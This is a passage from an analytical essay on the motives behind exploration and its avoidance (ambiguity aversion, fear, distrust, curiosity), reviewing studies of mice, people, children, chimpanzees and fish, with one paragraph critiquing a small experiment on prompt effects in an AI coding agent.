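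This is not very surprising, because Shen and Dayan fitted nine adjustable numbers for each mouse to only four or five summary figures. Another reason for caution is that the fitted values of α were higher for the mice with the familiar object than for the brave mice. That is odd if α is a stable trait, because one earlier encounter with an object shouldn't change it.

A reviewer of an earlier version, *Risking your Tail*, pointed out that experience should distinguish the two kinds of fear, because evidence gradually corrects a pessimistic belief but doesn't change a tendency to dwell on bad outcomes. Suppose attacks follow 5% of visits, and both mice in the example have learned this. The pessimist now values a visit at 0.45 and goes, while the other mouse still values it at −0.1 and stays away. Akiti's arena couldn't reveal this difference because nothing in it was dangerous, so both kinds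 of fear would disappear as the mice learned it was safe.

Another reviewer thought the behaviour was simple enough to have many explanations, and that the internal states in the model were "only a hypothesis". This seems fair, because recovering the amount of interest from simulated mice shows that the method works if the model is right, but not that real mice have such a pool of interest. Shen and Dayan did become more careful about α. The abstract of *Risking your Tail* describes brave mice as "generally more risk neutral", but the final version describes them only as potentially so.

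Akiti and colleagues had explained the same behaviour without assuming that mice plan. They proposed that mice differ in how threatening they initially take an object to be, then learn by trial and error how threatening it is. They also found that mice became bolder after losing the dopamine neurons that connect to the tail of the striatum, a brain region, which is good evidence that those neurons are involved in caution. But Shen and Dayan can explain this result in their own model if the neurons affect either how bad or how likely an attack seems, so the experiment does not show which kind of fear the mice had.

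### Ellsberg's urn

People can avoid an unfamiliar option even if it isn't dangerous. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You win a prize if you correctly name the colour of the next ball drawn.

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on red than on yellow. No single set of probabilities justifies both preferences. Red has a chance of 1/3, so someone who prefers it to black for its better odds must think that black has a chance below 1/3. They must then think that yellow has a chance above 1/3, so they should prefer yellow to red.

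Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. One explanation is that people judge each bet by its worst plausible odds, as in the Γ-maximin rule, which can lead an agent to refuse free information. The urn might have no black balls or no yellow balls, so the worst chance for each is 0. Red always has a chance of 1/3, so a bet on red looks better than a bet on either of the others.

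Disliking unknown odds is different from fearing a loss, because the prize is the same for every colour and the worst result of any bet is winning nothing. It also differs from believing that black is unlikely, since the same person also avoids yellow.

### Staying with the known odds

Ambiguity aversion matters for exploration because an agent can learn only from the options with unknown odds. Suppose an agent bets on this urn repeatedly, with each ball returned after the draw, and finds out only whether it won. The agent learns nothing about the odds of yellow by betting on red, since a losing ball could be yellow or black.

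This example is adapted from *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019). The agent thinks the urn is equally likely to hold 0, 30 or 60 yellow balls, so yellow has an average chance of 1/3, the same as red. It considers betting on yellow once, then staying with yellow if it wins and going back to red if it loses. A win would raise its estimate of yellow's chance to 5/9. If a winning bet pays 1, the plan adds 1/3 × (5/9 − 1/3), or about 0.074, to its expected payoff in each later round. An agent that doesn't mind ambiguity loses nothing on average by trying yellow, so it should try if even one later round remains.

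An ambiguity-averse agent works out its expected payoff for each possible mix of balls, then gives more weight to the mixes where this payoff is low. If λ measures how strongly it does this, it values a bet at

−(1/λ) × ln(average of e^(−λ × expected payoff)),

where the average is over the possible mixes. The table shows what the plan is worth to different agents, compared with always betting on red.

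| Aversion to ambiguity (λ) | Loss in the first round | Gain in each later round | Later rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.074 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.227 | 0.035 | 7 |
| No limit (worst odds only) | 0.333 | 0 | never worth it |

The agent in the last row imagines an urn with no yellow balls. With such an urn, it would lose a round by trying yellow and learn nothing useful, so it bets on red however many rounds are left.

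It will then win about a third of the time, as it expected. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, call such a choice self-confirming because it is the best choice given the agent's beliefs and never produces evidence against them. They proved that the more an agent dislikes ambiguity, the more choices can be self-confirming. In the long run, the agent learns the odds of whatever it keeps doing, but the odds of its other options stay unknown, so those options remain unattractive.

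An agent with a fearful prior can also get stuck in a routine, but only because it is nearly certain that anything else would be a disaster. The ambiguity-averse agent can get stuck without this belief. It may think there is a good chance that yellow is twice as likely as red and still never bet on yellow.

In their 2019 paper, Battigalli and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, even agents that plan ahead and deliberately experiment settle on self-confirming choices. If only one option has unknown odds, disliking ambiguity doesn't change which choices can be self-confirming, but an agent that dislikes it stops experimenting sooner and is less likely to end up with the best option.

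They give the example of a seller who knows that 90% of customers will buy at a low price. At a high price, either 80% will buy or nobody will, and the seller thinks these are equally likely. If the profit per sale is 1 at the low price and 1.5 at the high one, the low price earns 0.9 per customer, while the high price earns either 1.2 or nothing, for an average of 0.6. A patient seller should still try the high price on a few customers, since a single sale would prove that it is better. A seller who dislikes ambiguity will give up after fewer refusals, or never try, and may charge too little forever.

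The agent gets stuck only because it has to choose an option to learn about it. If it saw the colour of every ball, it would learn about yellow while betting on red. It would then end up making the best bet however much it disliked ambiguity, as long as its prior had not ruled out the truth.

Pourbabaee (2020), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, worked out how confident an ambiguity-averse agent must be before it will try an unfamiliar option. A safe project has a known return r, while a new one has either a high return H or a low return L. Random noise hides the new project's return, and the agent doesn't know how the noise is distributed. It plans as if an opponent chose the noise to harm it, although the opponent pays a penalty for straying too far from the most plausible distribution. A stronger aversion to ambiguity, A, means a smaller penalty. The agent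 tries the new project only if it thinks the chance of a high return is above

p* = (k − 1)η / (k − η),

where

η = (r − L + Aσ²δ/2) / (H − L) and k = ½ + ½√(1 + 8δσ²/(H − L)²).

Here σ is the size of the noise, δ is how fast the agent discounts the future, and η is the confidence the agent would need if trying the project taught it nothing. The threshold p* is lower than η because the agent also values what it would learn.

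Suppose the safe return is 1, the new project returns 2 or 0, and both σ and δ are 1. An agent that doesn't mind ambiguity will try the new project if it sees at least a 21% chance of the high return. The threshold rises to 31% when A is 0.5, to 45% when A is 1 and to 65% when A is 1.5. Once A reaches 2, the agent will not try the project unless it is certain of the high return.

Pourbabaee also considers the case where an expert provides separate information about the new project, with no ambiguity about how reliable it is. The agent then becomes more reluctant to try the project itself, because it can learn from the expert while still earning the safe return. An observer who saw only the agent's choices might conclude that it had lost interest in the project, when it had found a better way to learn about it.

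### Refusing to try but paying to be told

An agent that avoids an option because it dislikes unknown odds should welcome a chance to learn the odds without betting, while an agent with no interest in the option should not give up anything to learn them.

Anderson (2012) used this difference to test why people explore too little. In a laboratory experiment with six pairs of options, Anderson measured people's Gittins index for an unfamiliar option (the sure payment they would accept instead of trying it) and how much they would pay to be told its true average payoff. Ambiguity aversion should make the index too low and the amount they would pay for the information too high, and the results matched both predictions.

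An agent can avoid betting on unknown odds yet pay more than another agent to learn them, as an extreme case shows. Suppose an urn contains only black and yellow balls. It may be all black, all yellow or half of each, and these seem equally likely. A bet on either colour pays 1 if it wins. An agent that doesn't mind ambiguity values a bet at 1/2. If it knew the mix, it would win for certain in two cases and half the time in the third, for an average of 5/6, so it would pay up to 1/3 to find out. An agent that considers only the worst odds values either bet at 0 (assuming it can't toss a coin to choose the colour), so it would accept almost any sure payment instead. If it knew the mix, it could always pick a colour with at least an even chance, so it would pay up to 1/2 to find out.

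Someone with no interest in the options would have a low index and pay little to be told about them, while a curious person would tend to have a high index and pay a lot. People who avoid trying the option but pay a lot to be told about it therefore probably dislike acting on unknown odds.

This test may work less well when the agent can also bet on a red ball with a known chance of 1/3, as in Ellsberg's urn. The worst answer it could hear would leave it betting on red, as it would have done anyway, so an agent that considered only the worst case might pay nothing for the answer. Battigalli and colleagues say only that ambiguity-averse agents typically pay more.

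Poor planning could also explain Anderson's results. It is much harder to work out how much one can learn from trying an option several times than to see the use of being told the answer. People who plan badly could therefore undervalue trying the option and overvalue being told the answer, even if they don't dislike ambiguity.

Anderson's doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2001), tested why people explore too little. In its first experiment, they did so even though exploring had no extra cost and the familiar and unfamiliar options were equally risky. A second experiment suggested that impatience was not the main reason either. The third measured both the index and the payment for information, and the results did not fit risk aversion, impatience or random mistakes. Ambiguity aversion predicts that people's errors would change with small differences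 in the average and spread of the possible payoffs, but the errors varied only with the length of the game. Anderson concluded that ambiguity aversion and mental shortcuts were both likely causes.

People will sometimes pay for information even when it makes them worse off. In one experiment, participants played a game in which theory predicts higher profits when neither player knows how much the outcome is worth to the other. They did earn more without this information, but roughly half chose to play with it and were willing to pay for it. The experimenters suggested that these people were averse to ambiguity. That would fit Anderson's results, but so would curiosity about the other player, or a failure to see that the information would be harmful. The choice is better evidence that these people were interested in the information than that they were averse to ambiguity.

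### Whether somebody else knows the odds

In most versions of Ellsberg's experiment, somebody filled the urn and may know what is in it. Kadane argued that people who suspect a trick could reasonably prefer known odds. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, offers a related explanation. It is often wise not to trade with someone who knows more than you do, such as someone selling a used car, and people may apply this rule to the urn out of habit, even when the experimenter has no way to exploit them.

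Chen tested this by letting participants create the unknown odds for one another. In the first experiment, 418 people in Zurich took part in 16 sessions. Each chose one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, knowing that the choice would affect other people's bets but not their own. They could then bet on heads or tails in a fair coin toss, or on which symbol most of the others had chosen. A winning bet paid €4. Nobody in the room knew the odds for the symbols, and in 14 of the 16 sessions people preferred to bet on them.

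People may have had good reason to think that the symbols offered better odds, even though their preference looks like the opposite of ambiguity aversion. They tended to bet on the symbol they had chosen, perhaps because they thought others would choose the same one. Because the majority's choice wins, a symbol that each person is only slightly more likely to choose has a large advantage. If each of 27 other people has a 60% chance of choosing the heart, the heart will win more than 80% of the time. Someone who slightly disliked ambiguity could still prefer those odds to a fair coin.

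A second experiment removed this magnifying effect. The computer filled a virtual urn with the symbols the others had chosen and drew one at random, so a symbol chosen by 60% of people had only a 60% chance of winning. People still preferred the urn. In one session of 30 people, 63% bet on it. Chen concludes that few people, if any, dislike ambiguity enough for it to matter economically, but acknowledges that some may dislike it slightly and expect the urn to have better odds. Others may like ambiguity.

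Other experiments give conflicting results on whether ambiguity aversion disappears when no better-informed person is involved. Chen cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2020) in which other participants filled the urn and people showed no ambiguity aversion. But Oechssler and Roomets (2015) filled an urn mechanically, by letting balls bounce down a slope studded with nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing what they were for. Most people still avoided this urn, about as many as when a person had filled it. Chen objects that the instructions said the aim was to make the contents unpredictable, which may have led people to avoid the urn. That is possible, but the result is still a serious problem for the idea that suspicion explains all ambiguity aversion.

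More surprisingly, many people avoid unknown odds even when those odds are better. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) offered a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans a choice between a bet with known odds and an ambiguous bet that always had a better chance of winning, and 55% chose the known odds. Jabarian and Lazarus say this was not mainly because people misunderstood the choice.

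A bet with unknown odds can be better than one with known odds, whatever the unknown odds are. Suppose you draw two balls from an urn of black and yellow balls, putting the first one back before drawing the second, and win if the colours match. If a fraction p of the balls are black, your chance of winning is p² + (1 − p)², which is 1/2 for an even mix and higher for any other. So the bet beats a 49% chance of winning, even if you know nothing about the mix.

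People who judge bets by their worst odds should choose an ambiguous bet that always has the better odds, because its worst odds must be better too. Suspicion about how somebody filled the urn is no reason to refuse it either, although someone might distrust the whole experiment. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity itself, not because it could lead to a worse result. Another possible explanation is that people avoid bets whose odds are hard to work out. Chen cites a finding by Halevy (2007) that supports this explanation. People who were neutral about ambiguity could correctly combine the chances in a lottery with several stages, but those who were sensitive to ambiguity almost always failed to.

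### Too much to learn at once

Difficulty can discourage people from exploring even when they have no bets to evaluate. In the experiment with decks of cards, people usually chose to learn about the less familiar table, but they preferred the more familiar one when they knew very little about either, perhaps because of this difficulty. The researchers suggest that people have limited mental capacity, so they avoid uncertainty when there is too much to handle at once and return to it when they have learned more.

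Most of the time people preferred the less familiar table, but they preferred the more familiar one when they knew little about both. Limited capacity explains this reversal. Fear is an unlikely explanation, because no card carried a loss. A lack of interest would have made people indifferent between the tables, and a constant dislike of unknown odds would have made them prefer the more familiar table throughout.

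It might also explain some results that look like ambiguity aversion. A person who finds it tiring to keep track of an unfamiliar option may refuse to try it, yet be glad to pay for a simple answer, as Anderson's participants were. This person should explore more if someone else records the results for them, even if the odds are just as uncertain. A person who dislikes unknown odds would get little comfort from the record until it was long enough to reveal the odds.

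## Whether distrust makes agents explore more or less

Distrust reduces exploration in some studies and increases it in others. Children who see their lives as unpredictable seek less information than other children, while chimpanzees seek more when their options keep changing places. These findings may not conflict, because the children and the chimpanzees may have doubted different things, and some doubts are reasons to explore while others are reasons not to.

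If this is right, the results should be consistent once we sort the studies by the kind of trust that was missing. But some studies test this better than others. In some, the researchers changed the environment themselves, while in others they compared people or animals that already differed, perhaps in several ways. Few researchers measured what their subjects believed, and some assumed an animal was distrustful because of where it lived or because its surroundings had changed.

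### Options that may have changed

Haux, Engelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees adapt their exploration to key properties of the environment*, gave 15 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Kenya a choice between two sets of four covered trays. Every tray in the safe set held a quarter of an apple. In the uncertain set, two trays held half an apple each and two were empty, so the sets were worth the same on average. Before choosing, a chimpanzee had one minute to open as many lids as it liked by pulling ropes, but it couldn't take the food. It then got the contents of one tray drawn at random from the set it chose.

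Each chimpanzee faced this choice up to 32 times in a stable environment and up to 32 times in a changing one. In the stable environment, each set stayed on the same side and the food stayed in the same trays. In the changing one, the sets switched sides and the food moved around within the uncertain set. The chimpanzees opened more trays in the changing environment, although individuals varied a great deal.

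This fits the theory that agents re-check options that may have changed. In the stable environment, a chimpanzee has little left to find out after a few trials. In the changing one, what it saw last time may no longer be true, but what it sees now will still be true when it chooses a minute later. Looking was also safe and took little effort. Because the researchers controlled the changes and tested every chimpanzee in both environments, the changes very probably caused the difference. It is less clear whether the chimpanzees *expected* change, since nobody measured their beliefs. Food in a new place may simply have caught their interest.

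Much of this looking also had little practical use. A chimpanzee that understood the set-up could tell the sets apart by opening a single tray, because only the safe set had quarter apples. Yet the chimpanzees opened about half the trays on average. They looked at just one set in a median of 57% of trials in the changing environment and 42% in the stable one, which makes sense if seeing one set reveals what the other must be. But Haux and colleagues also cite experiments in which chimpanzees sought information they couldn't use, so curiosity may account for some of the extra looking.

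Xu, Harms and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration*, found that children who had experienced more unpredictability explored less. Children aged 10 to 13 answered 38 questions about their lives, such as whether they had moved frequently or their parents were often late to pick them up. They then played 80 games of the Horizon task, in which a player sees three results from one slot machine and one from another before choosing freely between them.

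In the first study, with 78 children, those whose unpredictability scores were one standard deviation higher chose the less familiar machine about 2 percentage points less often. The average child chose it 52% of the time. An online replication with 84 children found a larger drop, of about 5 points, from an average of 48%. In both samples, the association was stronger in games with six free choices than in games with one, though this difference was barely statistically significant. A constant dislike of unfamiliar machines would have had the same effect in both kinds of game, so it can't explain the difference.

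The researchers checked several other explanations. These children did not favour whichever machine had paid more so far, as they would have if they had been impatient for rewards. They avoided the less familiar machine most clearly when it had paid more. The association held after the researchers allowed for family income, working memory, and anxiety (in the first study) or stress (in the second). Parents' reports of bad events in the children's lives did not predict exploration. Nor did the children seem to describe everything as unstable, because their answers about food and money correlated little with their answers about parental monitoring.

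Xu and colleagues conclude that the children had a habit of sticking with what was familiar. The children were more likely to repeat the last choice the computer had made for them, but mainly when that choice was the machine they knew better. The conclusion nearly restates the result, since sticking with the familiar machine in a two-machine game is the same as not exploring.

The children may have learned at home that nothing stays the same for long. Someone who thinks this has less reason to try a new machine, even with six choices left, because what they learn about it may soon stop being true. But the study measured beliefs about home, not about slot machines, and the instructions said that each machine was fairly consistent within a game. The questionnaire also combined several kinds of trust. A parent who breaks promises gives a child reason to doubt people, frequent moves give reason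 to doubt that things will last, and worrying about having enough food is closer to doubt about safety. We can't tell from the total score which of these mattered. The finding is also a correlation, so something else about these children's lives could have produced both their answers and their choices.

The first group of children also played a second game, where unpredictability made no apparent difference. They had 14 minutes to pick apples in four orchards. Each harvest from a tree gave about 88% as many apples as the one before, and walking to a fresh tree took 6 or 12 seconds. On average, the children moved on too soon to collect the most apples, but those with higher unpredictability scores moved on no sooner or later than the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two games gave different results because the orchards involved less uncertainty. A player meets two new machines in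 every Horizon game, but the trees in an orchard are much the same, so after the first few there is little left to be unsure about. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the children were avoiding the unknown and were not reluctant to move on in general. However, the researchers could not test it because they did not vary the uncertainty within the orchards.

### When switching is not exploring

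Paranoid people appear to react to instability in the opposite way, by switching too much. In *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*, Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020) had people choose repeatedly among three decks of cards. Each turn won 100 points or lost 50. The best deck won 90% of the time, the middle one 50% and the worst one 10%. These odds moved to different decks whenever a player picked the best deck on nine of ten consecutive turns. Halfway through, the odds also changed without warning to 80%, 40% and 20%.

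The researchers measured paranoia with a questionnaire. They tested 32 people in the laboratory, half of whom had a psychiatric diagnosis, and 307 people online, using four versions of the task. Online, the 73 more paranoid people were more likely to leave a deck that had just won. In the version that matched the laboratory task, they did so 13% of the time in the first half, compared with 4% for the others. They were about as likely as the others to stay with a deck after a loss, and they earned fewer points overall.

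Reed and colleagues then fitted a learning model to these choices. In the laboratory and in the matching online version, the more paranoid people seemed to start out expecting more change, but the difference was not statistically significant across all four online versions together. The model also infers this expectation from the choices, partly by assumption. It assumes that how randomly people choose depends on how changeable they think the task is, so erratic switching can count as evidence that they expect change.

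Even someone who expects change has little reason to leave a deck that is winning. Suppose a player knows the odds of all three decks and is using the best one, but thinks there is a chance v that the computer has just shuffled the odds at random. The current deck now has a 0.9 − 0.4v chance of winning, the middle deck 0.5, and the worst 0.1 + 0.4v. The current deck is the best choice for any v below 1, and a win makes it more likely that nothing has changed. But as v approaches 1, the decks become almost equally good, and the player loses almost nothing by choosing at random.

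Leaving a winning deck could still be exploration if the player did it to check whether another deck had improved. Rouault, Weiss and colleagues (2022) offer a way to tell in *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments*. They showed 33 people sequences of tilted bars that came from one of two overlapping categories. In one condition, people watched and reported which category the computer was using. In the other, they pressed keys to draw bars from a category and had to work out which key drew from which category. The right answer reversed from time to time.

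People changed their answers on 32% of trials when they were only watching and on 22% when they had control. When they were only watching, their answers didn't affect what information they got, so switching couldn't be a way to explore. When they had control, they needed more evidence before they switched and were less confident when they did. They were also more likely to keep the new answer on the next trial, as if they were testing it.

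By this standard, the more paranoid people's switching doesn't look much like exploration. In the two online versions where the odds changed halfway through, they chose more randomly than the others, which we wouldn't expect if they had left a deck to test one alternative properly. Their switching also delayed the changes they apparently expected, because the decks swapped odds only after a player had mostly stuck with the best one. In the laboratory, the more paranoid people went through an average of 2.5 swaps, compared with 4.8 for the others.

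The researchers also reanalysed data from rats that had received methamphetamine, a drug that can make people paranoid. These rats left winning options more often too, but they also stayed with losing ones more often. An animal checking for change would have no obvious reason to do both. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* found that more paranoid people left winning decks more often before the pandemic lockdown and during reopening, but not during the lockdown. The switching therefore seems to depend on people's circumstances as well as their personalities.

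### A teacher who may have left something out

Studies of teaching show more clearly that doubt can increase exploration. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschool children a toy made of coloured pipes with four functions that were hard to spot: a tube that squeaked when pulled, a light, a pad that played notes and a hidden mirror. Most of the children saw the squeak first, but in different ways.

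| What the child saw | Kinds of action the child tried | Other functions the child found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| An adult taught the squeak | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| An adult taught it, then had to leave | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| An adult seemed to find it by accident | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as a sensible inference. A helpful teacher who knew about other functions would have shown them, so a full lesson that includes only one suggests there are no others. Suppose a child initially thinks there is an even chance that the toy has a second function, and expects a teacher to show it with probability t if it exists. After a lesson with only one function, the child should put the chance of a second at (1 − t)/(2 − t).

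| How likely the teacher is to show everything (t) | Chance of a second function after the lesson |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 |

A child who trusts the teacher completely therefore has nothing left to look for. If the teacher doesn't know the toy or has to leave partway through, the child can infer very little from not being shown other functions.

A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether children explore a toy more after overhearing a lesson for an adult than after overhearing one for another child. A good teacher chooses what to show according to what the learner already knows, so a lesson for another child should be a better guide to the toy. Children who overheard a lesson to another child tried 3.9 kinds of action on average, not many more than the 3.1 of children who had the lesson themselves. Those who overheard the same lesson to a parent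 tried 5.3. They were just as likely to learn how to make the toy squeak, so inattention probably doesn't explain the difference.

In these experiments, the child has little reason to doubt the adult's honesty but must judge whether a true demonstration is also complete. In *Sins of omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) studied how children respond when they catch a teacher leaving things out. According to MIT News' *The whole truth*, children aged six and seven played with a toy until they knew everything it did, then watched a teacher puppet show a student puppet its wind-up mechanism. Some children had a toy with no other functions, while others had one that also had lights, a spinning globe and music. The children rated the teacher's helpfulness from 1 to 20, and those who knew about the missing functions gave much lower ratings.

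In a second experiment, the teacher brought out a new toy with four functions and demonstrated only one. Six-year-olds who had earlier seen the teacher give an incomplete lesson explored this toy more thoroughly than those who had seen a complete one. This is strong evidence that doubting a source makes children explore more, because the researchers produced the doubt themselves and children of about this age rated such a teacher lower in the first experiment.

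Both studies use children who trusted a teacher as the comparison. In the pipe experiment, children with a reason to doubt that a lesson was complete explored about as much as children who had had no lesson. Doubt seems to have removed a reason to stop exploring rather than added a reason to start. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* also notes earlier work in which teachers' open-ended questions passed on useful knowledge without discouraging exploration. This fits the same account, because a question doesn't suggest that there is nothing else to find.

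### Danger that may pass

A child risks almost nothing by exploring a squeaking toy. Exploring can be riskier for killifish, the small fish that Gabora and Colgan (1990) studied in *A Model of the Mechanisms Underlying Exploratory Behaviour*. Some of the fish came from Lake Opinicon in Ontario, where bass, pike and perch may eat them. The others came from Fish Lake, which has no such predators and where killifish may have lived in isolation for about 10,000 years.

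Because killifish live in schools, the researchers tested them five at a time. They opened a door into an unfamiliar tank containing bottles, a flower pot and patterned walls, and counted how often the fish crossed the lines of a grid over the next 20 minutes.

| | Fish Lake (no predators) | Lake Opinicon (predators) |
|---|---|---|
| Time of peak activity | 5 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Crossings per minute at the peak | 51.7 | 45.3 |
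| Total crossings in 20 minutes | 335 | 497 |

The fish from the dangerous lake started later and their activity peaked lower, but they moved about 48% more in total. They were still more active at the end than at the beginning, so a longer test might have shown a bigger difference. If the researchers had stopped after eight minutes, they would probably have concluded that fish from the safe lake explored more.

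Gabora and Colgan explain the delay as the result of competition between a tendency to explore and a tendency to avoid predators. Exploring without finding anything weakens both, but the tendency to avoid predators also weakens while the fish stays still. This makes sense because predators search for fish, while fish usually have to search for food. A fish that waits and sees no predator therefore learns that the tank is probably safe, but not whether it contains food.

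Suppose a predator, if there is one, has a 20% chance of appearing each minute, and a fish won't move until it thinks the chance that there is a predator is below 5%. A fish that initially puts that chance at 10% has to wait four minutes without seeing a predator, while one that puts it at 50% has to wait 14. Both then explore, because waiting has removed much of their fear without reducing their interest. The timid mice differed because their interest in the strange object faded before their fear did.

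The researchers also built a computer model with the two tendencies. They reproduced all the differences between the two curves by changing only how fast the fear faded. This shows that a difference in caution could be enough to explain the results, but not that it was the cause.

The evidence about the fish themselves is thin. The researchers tested only three groups from each lake, and they assumed how fearful the fish were based on which lake they came from. The lakes could also differ in other ways. Some of the swimming may not have been exploration. The Fish Lake killifish mostly swam together at a steady speed, exploring one region at a time. Those from Lake Opinicon darted from place to place and then stayed still for long periods. A frightened fish looking for cover might do the same, so some of their extra activity could be a sign of fear.

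### Actions that may not matter

An agent can also think exploring is pointless because nothing it does will make a difference. Suppose the agent with the two boxes thinks there is a chance u that its payoff will be the same whichever box it opens. Information can help only if the agent's choice matters, so the value of information over two rounds falls from 1/12 to (1 − u)/12. If opening the unfamiliar box also takes effort worth 0.02, the agent should explore only when u is below 0.76.

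Psychologists use the term "learned helplessness" for a lasting belief of this kind that comes from experience with events one can't control. *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration* (Shimomura and Morita, 2024) describes a lack of exploration and poor learning in new environments as typical of learned helplessness.

*Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* (Raab, Foord and colleagues, 2022) shows why such a belief could be hard to change. In one of its examples, a girl always behaves well at a friend's house because she thinks she has to earn her dessert. She can't find out whether this is true unless she sometimes behaves badly. Someone who never makes an effort because they believe it is useless has the same problem, as does an agent that never checks whether a trap it fears is real.

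In their experiment, 90 people aged 8 to 25 chose between coloured planes flying among three islands. One pilot flew to the island indicated by the plane's colour, so the player's choice decided the destination. The other flew a fixed route whichever plane the player chose. The pilots switched without notice over 360 flights. On each flight, only one of the two planes on offer would reveal which pilot was flying, because the other would go to the same island with either pilot. Even the children could tell the pilots apart to some extent, but older participants were more accurate and made better use of the revealing planes. Younger participants relied more on evidence they came across through random choices.

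The researchers varied how much control people had and regularly asked them which pilot was flying, to measure their beliefs about control. But they were testing how exploration reveals control, not whether people who believe they have none explore less. Their results also suggest that moderate doubt about control could encourage exploration, because an agent that is unsure whether its actions matter has a reason to find out, and only an agent that is nearly certain they don't matter has no reason to try.

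Another kind of distrust is doubting that an environment has much to offer. Shimomura and Morita had 198 people choose between pictures with unknown chances of winning a coin. A coin was worth about 100 points in half of the 30 blocks of choices and about 20 in the other half, and participants knew this in advance. The researchers avoided making wins rarer in the low-value blocks because that might have made people feel less in control.

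People made slightly better choices in the rich blocks, where rewards were large. Out of about 300 choices in each condition, a typical participant chose the picture with the better record 181 times in the rich blocks and 176 times in the poor ones. A model of their choices suggested that they chose less randomly and forgot less in the rich blocks. They tended to avoid uncertain options in both conditions, with no clear difference between the two. The researchers had expected people to explore uncertain options more in the rich blocks.

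A planner would not have explored more in the rich blocks either. If every coin is worth five times as much, the costs and gains of exploring both grow fivefold, so the best plan stays the same. The extra randomness in the poor blocks may just mean that people were less careful when mistakes cost them less. This experiment therefore doesn't test the part of promise that matters most for exploration, which is whether an untried option might be better than a familiar one.

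In *Trust Over Fear*, WUJI (2026) tested whether expressing trust in an AI coding agent makes it investigate more. Across nine debugging problems, with five runs per condition, Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 48 investigative steps per run with trusting instructions, 31 with threatening ones and 28 with neither. But the trusting instructions also included a five-step debugging method, which could easily have caused the difference by itself. The experiment used one model and one codebase, and WUJI both designed the instructions and judged what counted as a hidden problem. An earlier comparison in the paper also reports an impossible result, 51 hidden problems out of a total of 33. The experiment is very weak evidence about trust, and it varied how much trust the instructions expressed in the agent, not how much the agent trusted its environment.

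### How far the kind of trust explains the results

The table leaves out the coding experiment and the studies of control because none of them tests whether an agent's distrust of its environment changes how much it explores.

| Study | What the subjects may have doubted | Evidence for the doubt | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haux and colleagues | That options stay in place | Presumed | Manipulation | More exploration |
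| Bonawitz and colleagues | That a lesson is complete | Presumed | Manipulation | More than after a full lesson |
| Gweon and colleagues | That a teacher shows everything | Ratings in a separate experiment | Manipulation | More than with a trusted teacher |
| Xu and colleagues | That home life is predictable and secure | Questionnaire | Correlation | Less in one task, no difference in the other |
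| Reed and colleagues | That good options stay good | Inferred from choices | Correlation | More switching, probably not exploration |
| Gabora and Colgan | That a new place is safe | Presumed from the home lake | Comparison of two populations | Later, but more activity in total |
| Shimomura and Morita | That rewards are large | Presumed from the instructions | Manipulation | More random choices, no clear change in seeking information |

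Sorting the studies this way resolves part of the conflict. The chimpanzees had reason to doubt what they had seen before, and the children with the toys had reason to doubt that they had seen everything. Both could check for themselves, and both explored more. These are also the studies in which the researchers created the doubt, so they are the best evidence here that distrust can increase exploration.

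The evidence that distrust reduces exploration is weaker. It comes mainly from the children with unpredictable lives. They explored less in only one of two tasks, and their questionnaire scores combined several kinds of doubt. The killifish results suggest that fear of danger may delay exploration without reducing the total, but the study had too few groups to be conclusive.

Instability is the hardest case to sort this way. The chimpanzees, the children with unpredictable lives and the paranoid card players all had some reason to expect change, but the chimpanzees looked more, the children looked less and the card players switched erratically. The theory could explain these results if the chimpanzees doubted only their old knowledge, while the others doubted that new knowledge would last. But nobody measured this difference, and we could easily assign whichever doubt fits the result.

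Experimenters could test the explanation with the same trays by sometimes swapping the two sets after the chimpanzee has looked but before it chooses. The environment would be even less stable, but looking would help less, and wouldn't help at all if they swapped the sets at random half the time. A chimpanzee that looks in order to choose better should then open fewer trays as it learns this, while one that is just curious about where the food is might keep opening them.

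## What behaviour can and cannot show about the motive

Suppose again that the known box gives a reward of 0.55. With two rounds left, an improver and a curious agent both open the unknown box first, so an observer can't tell from this choice which kind of agent made it.

The last round is more revealing. An improver that hasn't yet opened the unknown box now takes the known one, since 0.55 is more than 0.5. But an agent that still opens the unknown box need not be curious. At least three kinds of agent would do so:

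- A distrustful agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the known box is empty. It expects 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 from that box, which is slightly less than 0.5.
- A curious agent values finding out what the unknown box pays at 0.1, so opening it is worth 0.6 in all.
- An over-optimistic agent has no interest in knowledge, but thinks the unknown box pays 60% of the time. Opening it is also worth 0.6.

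Strictly speaking, the distrustful and over-optimistic agents are exploiting, because each chooses the box that looks best given its beliefs. An observer who doesn't know those beliefs can't tell whether the agents are exploiting or exploring.

An experimenter can tell these agents apart by changing the last round. Guaranteeing the known box's payment removes the distrustful agent's reason to avoid that box. Promising to reveal what the unknown box would have paid, whichever box the agent opens, removes the curious agent's reason to open the unknown box, because it can take the 0.55 from the known box and still learn what the other would have paid.

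| Agent | Two rounds left | Last round | Last round, known box guaranteed | Last round, result revealed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improver | Unknown | Known | Known | Known |
| Distrustful | Unknown | Unknown | Known | Unknown |
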